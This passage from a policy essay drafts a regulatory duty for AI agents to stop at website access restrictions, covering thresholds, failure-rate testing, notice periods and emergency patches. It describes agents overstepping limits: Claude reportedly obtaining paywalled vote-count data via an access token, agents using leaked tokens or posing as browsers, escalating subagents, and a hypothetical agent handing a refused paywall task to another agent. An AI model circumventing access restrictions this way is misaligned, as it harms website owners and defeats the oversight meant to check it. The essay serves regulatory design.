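4. Duty: The company must take effective measures to make its agents identify themselves truthfully, stop at a restriction, tell the user what stopped them, and not work around it.
5. Limit: Agents may work around a restriction in at most one in 1,000 of the tasks in which they meet one. The company must show which version is running and may not forbid good-faith testing.
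6. Notice: The company must send the regulator test results 10 business days before a material change. If website owners can act on the change, it must also publish a notice 30 business days before.
7. Urgent fixes: A fix that stops continuing harm, and only narrows what agents can do, may go live at once. The company must tell the regulator within 24 hours, explain the fix within five business days and send test results within 15.
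8. Incidents: If an agent works around a restriction and obtains private data or alters someone else's system, the company must tell the regulator and the owner within 72 hours of finding out.
9. Complaints: The company must answer website owners within 14 business days. If 50 owners complain about one change within 30 business days, it must tell the regulator within another five.
10. Notes: The regulator publishes examples and can update them after four weeks' consultation.
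11. Review: The regulator reviews the numbers every year, and the duty expires after three years unless the regulator renews it.
12. Penalties: The maximum fine is 1% of worldwide turnover for a missing test or report, and 10% for failing to take effective measures.

The notice and complaint clauses adapt the UK's Fair Ranking requirement for Google, but the exemption for urgent fixes is new.

### Whom the duty binds

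Platform laws measure a service's size by its number of users, which works badly for agents. One customer can run 200 agents, and a purchasing agent with a few thousand business customers could visit more websites than a popular chatbot.

American proposals mostly set thresholds based on computing power and money. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties start when a developer has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The heaviest start at $5 billion and $10 billion respectively. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) discusses an earlier draft bill with a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, which would probably affect only a small number of leading developers.

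These figures are fairly easy to check, but they have little to do with how an agent behaves on a website. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly argues that computing power is a useful first screen but not a way to govern a model after training. The US House of Representatives bill also lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. Officials would need to lower them if training became more efficient and a capable model needed less computing power.

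A threshold based on capability would be more direct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats a system as frontier if it performs at most a year behind the best systems on a broad set of tests. But people often learn what a system can do only after it has been trained or even released, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

| Threshold | Who falls in | Who falls out |
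|---|---|---|
| 45 million monthly users in the EU | ChatGPT | A business agent with few but very active customers |
| 10²⁶ training operations | A developer of very large models, even if it offers no agent | A company that builds an agent on someone else's model |
| At most a year behind the best | A new laboratory with a strong model and no customers | A maker of small, cheap agents, which can still misbehave |
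| $500 million annual revenue | A few leading developers | A start-up with a popular agent |
| 10 million agent tasks a month | Any company running agents on a large scale | A small company with a reckless agent |

The draft's threshold is based on the number of tasks because the harm grows with the number of visits. Missing a small company is tolerable because the usual harm, a bypassed paywall, is minor. Outsiders can't see how many tasks a company's agents perform, so the regulator would need the power to demand the figure. It would also need the power, which the Commission has under the DMA, to designate a company below the threshold after an investigation.

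Tasks that business customers run on the company's model also count. If a bank builds an agent on that model, the company must supply the model with the safeguard switched on, and the bank is responsible if it switches the safeguard off.

### What counts as a restriction

*The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) describes small informal tests in September in which agents met several kinds of barrier. Anthropic's own blocklist stopped its coding tool from sending any request to Reddit or the BBC. Other websites name Claude's bots in robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated visitors should leave alone. CNN's server refused Claude but returned a normal page to an ordinary request, and Booking.com's firewall presented a check meant to keep out bots.

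All of these are restrictions under the draft. An agent that posed as an ordinary browser to get the CNN page would be working around a restriction, but an agent that read about the same event on a website open to it would not. Reading a copy of the CNN page in a public archive is a harder case, and the regulator would have to settle it in its notes.

Another hard case involves vote counts from the US state of Georgia. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that customers usually have to pay for this data, but Claude got it from the online dashboard by asking for an access token. The counts were public totals, and Claude did not open or change any voter registration records. If the server gave a token to anyone who asked, a company could argue that nothing restricted access. Under the draft, the fee counts as a restriction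 if the agent had reason to notice it.

A large shop could use this definition to keep out rival shopping agents. The draft still requires the agent to stop, since an agent can't judge in the middle of a task whether a block breaks competition law. The agent's maker can complain to a competition authority, but the block stays in place until the authority decides, which could take years.

### How often an agent may fail

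The draft's limit of 0.1% applies only to tasks in which an agent meets a restriction, because most outputs involve none and counting them all would understate the circumvention rate. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Mythos Preview circumvented restrictions in under 0.01% of all outputs. If one output in 200 involved a restriction, a rate of 0.01% of all outputs would be 2% of the relevant ones, or 20 times the limit.

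Before a release, the regulator gives the agent 4,750 varied tasks on websites built for the test, and the agent passes if it commits no more than one violation. After the release, the company searches its logs every month. If its agents met 10 million restrictions a month, the limit would still allow 10,000 workarounds, so the company has to report any serious incident, however low its overall rate is.

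The penalty clause must also define a violation. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) puts most civil penalties in the FRONTIER Act at up to $1 million per violation per day. If this draft used that formula and counted each workaround as a violation, a company within the limit could owe $10 billion for 10,000 workarounds. The draft instead fines a company only for its own failures.

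Outsiders can help check the figures only if they know which version they are testing. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their models. None lets an outsider confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in its safety tests. Six have terms that restrict or could discourage benchmarking. Better identification is technically possible, since one hosting service, Replicate, already labels each version with a hash, a code computed from its contents. The draft also adopts Abraham and Bucknall's proposal for legal protection of good-faith testers.

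### A routine update

The notice clause depends on what counts as a "material" change. The US House of Representatives bill covers a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as a new feature, that "necessitates" a risk assessment. This is close to circular, and the bill leaves the criteria to later regulations. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three more concrete triggers:

- a shift in what the model can do or refuses to do;
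- measurable drift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts;
- a change to a component such as the system prompt, a filter or a tool.

In the draft, a change is material if it introduces new weights or a new tool, or clearly alters how agents treat restrictions. The company only has to log other component changes, so that it doesn't have to notify the regulator every time someone rewords a sentence in the system prompt.

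Suppose a company wants to switch its agent to a new model on Monday 7 June 2027. Ignoring public holidays, it must send the regulator its test results by 24 May. If each task takes ten minutes and the regulator runs 50 at a time, its own test takes about 16 hours. On 7 June an inspector can open an ordinary account and check that the agent is running the version the regulator tested.

Website owners can't do anything about new weights, so the company does not have to notify them. The CMA used similar reasoning when it shortened the notice for ranking changes that publishers can't act on. If every update needed 30 business days' notice, a company that released a model every two months and announced each one only when it was ready would spend about 70% of its time waiting for notice periods to end.

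But if the update also changes the name the agent identifies itself by, owners who block the old name in robots.txt need to add the new one. The company must therefore announce the change by 26 April. It can avoid delaying the model by keeping the old name until later.

The test is the weak point, because a version with a true violation rate of 0.05%, half the legal limit, would fail it about two times in three. In practice, the company would have to aim for a rate nearer 0.01%. If a version narrowly fails, the regulator should give it a longer test, and there is time for one before 7 June.

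The regulator can't veto the release, although a failed test would be good evidence that the company's measures don't work. American proposals differ on this. The Senate bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models for government testing before release. The Great American AI Act draft relies on private audits after training and gives no agency a veto, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A veto seems excessive for an agent that sometimes bypasses a paywall, since the company can withdraw the new version within a day.

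### An emergency patch

At 6 p.m. on Friday 9 July, the company's staff discover that its agent has been getting past paywalls with access tokens that website owners accidentally left in public code. A filter could stop this by morning.

The filter clearly changes how agents treat restrictions, and owners could respond by cancelling the tokens. Without an exemption, the company would have to publish a notice and wait until 20 August. At 500 workarounds a day, about 20,000 more would occur during the wait. Everyone else would also learn from the notice where to find working tokens.

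The UK requirement has no exemption for urgent fixes, although Google warned the CMA that delays could expose users to spam and malware. The US House of Representatives bill avoids this delay by letting a developer publish its report on the day it deploys a modified model, but that gives the regulator no time to test anything before deployment.

Under the draft, the filter goes live on Saturday morning and the company tells the regulator by Sunday morning. If the agent obtained private data, the incident report is due by 6 p.m. on Monday. The regulator receives an explanation by 16 July and test results by 30 July, and until it has those results it must rely on the company's claim that the filter works.

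Like the program that Anthropic added after its agents' break-ins, this filter doesn't change the model's tendencies. If the company later removed the filter because a new model seemed better behaved, the removal would be a material change and need a test.

A company in a hurry might call every change an urgent fix, so the draft exempts only changes that narrow what agents can do. The company couldn't use the exemption to release a new model that also fixed the problem. If retraining were the only remedy, the company would have to switch the feature off while it waited.

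The patch could also block too much. If the filter stopped agents at every password, they could no longer pay a bill from a user's account, even at the user's request. The draft sets no limit on needless stops, so the regulator's test should include ordinary tasks the agent has permission to complete. Customers who stay on an older version might not get the filter, so the company's report should state which versions remain unprotected.

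### A kind of agent the drafters did not foresee

On Monday 6 September the company releases an agent that can delegate tasks to agents from other companies. A user asks for an article behind a newspaper's paywall. The company's agent stops, reports the restriction and passes the job to a research agent whose maker has a subscription. The research agent opens the article and sends back the full text.

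The ability to hire other agents counts as a new tool, so the company notified the regulator by 23 August and sent its test results. The agent passed because it was tested alone. After the launch, the regulator sees two sets of logs, and neither shows a violation, because one agent stopped as required and the other used a valid password.

The draft prohibits gaining access "by any route", which probably covers the first agent. But its maker would say it had only asked another company for help. The second company would say it had paid for the subscription and knew nothing of the refusal. The duty doesn't bind the second company anyway if its agents carry out fewer than 10 million tasks a month.

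Newspapers are unlikely to notice quickly, because the visits look like an ordinary subscriber's. Suppose the fiftieth complaint arrives on 18 October, the last day that counts. The company tells the regulator by 25 October, and the regulator can update its notes by 22 November, 11 weeks after the launch. The new notes could require an agent that hands on a job to hand on the refusal with it. To bind the smaller company, the regulator would have to designate it or change the threshold.

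Some warning signs are already visible. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview, as summarised in *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, separately counted subagents (helper agents) that escalated their permissions, and found a rate below 0.01%. A company can watch for this among its own agents, but neither company in the example can see the whole chain.

### Three ways to write the duty

The draft combines a broad duty with a detailed test. A legislature could instead list the forbidden methods, state only the result it wants, or have each company write a rule for the regulator to approve.

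| Event | Detailed rule: no bypassing of listed barriers | Broad duty: respect limits on access | Company-written rule, approved by the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine update | Everyone can run the same test | The company and the regulator may disagree about what to test | The test fits the product, but results are hard to compare between companies |
| Emergency patch | The company need not fix a method missing from the list | The company must fix it, and can do so at once | Quick if the approved rule includes an emergency procedure |
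| Agent that hires other agents | No breach until someone amends the list | Covered at once, but the companies dispute who is responsible | The company can add a rule before launch, but has little reason to write a strict one |

A detailed rule works best for the routine update and worst for the new agent, while the reverse is true of the broad duty. For access restrictions, it seems best to put the broad duty in the law and the detailed examples in notes that the regulator can change within weeks.

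Company-written rules could help with questions that depend on the product, such as how an agent should word its report to the user. They are a poor choice for the restriction itself, because it protects website owners, who have no say in what the company writes. Two companies' approved rules might also be incompatible when their agents work together.

For catastrophic risks, the US House of Representatives bill comes fairly close to the third approach. Large developers would write their own frameworks, subject to minimum requirements set by a Commerce Department official, and would have to follow those frameworks. Licensed private organisations would assess the frameworks of the very largest developers. The bill has no general duty to respect access limits. However, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam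 wanted to add language on containing AI after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

### An easier duty and a harder one

A duty to disclose that a system is an AI is much simpler to enforce. The regulator can ask each new version the same few hundred questions, and a program can recognise most wrong answers. If an update makes a chatbot claim to be human, the company can correct the system prompt the same day. But disclosure to the user may not be enough for new products. If an agent telephones a restaurant to book a table, the person who answers won't see a notice on the user's screen. The duty should therefore require disclosure to anyone who deals with the AI, not only its user.

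A ban on manipulating users is much harder to apply. After a routine update, a companion chatbot might say "I'll miss you" twice as often, and graders would disagree about whether that was manipulation or warmth. The vagueness matters less in an emergency, because a company can withdraw a version that is plainly harming people before anyone defines manipulation. But the ban would be close to useless for an agent that negotiates car prices, because it is built to persuade.

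A regulator could make more progress by banning a few specific tactics, such as inventing a deadline or pleading with users who are trying to leave. These bans would miss subtler methods, so the rules would also need to require companies to look for manipulation and record what they did about it.

The same comparison gives a rough order for other behaviours, starting with those that suit advance rules best.

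| Behaviour | Can an inspector recognise a breach? | Form that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing that it is an AI | Nearly always, with an automated test | Detailed rule |
| Stopping at an access restriction | Usually, from the agent's logs | Broad duty, with tests in the notes |
| Referring suicidal users to help | Often, though subtle messages are hard to find | Common test, published results and a limit |
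| Refusing help with weapons | Yes, with expert graders, but one failure may be too many | Testing before release, with power to stop it |
| Avoiding flattery | Graders often disagree | Company-written tests that the regulator reviews |
| Not manipulating users | Only for specific tactics | A few narrow bans and a duty to manage the remaining risk |
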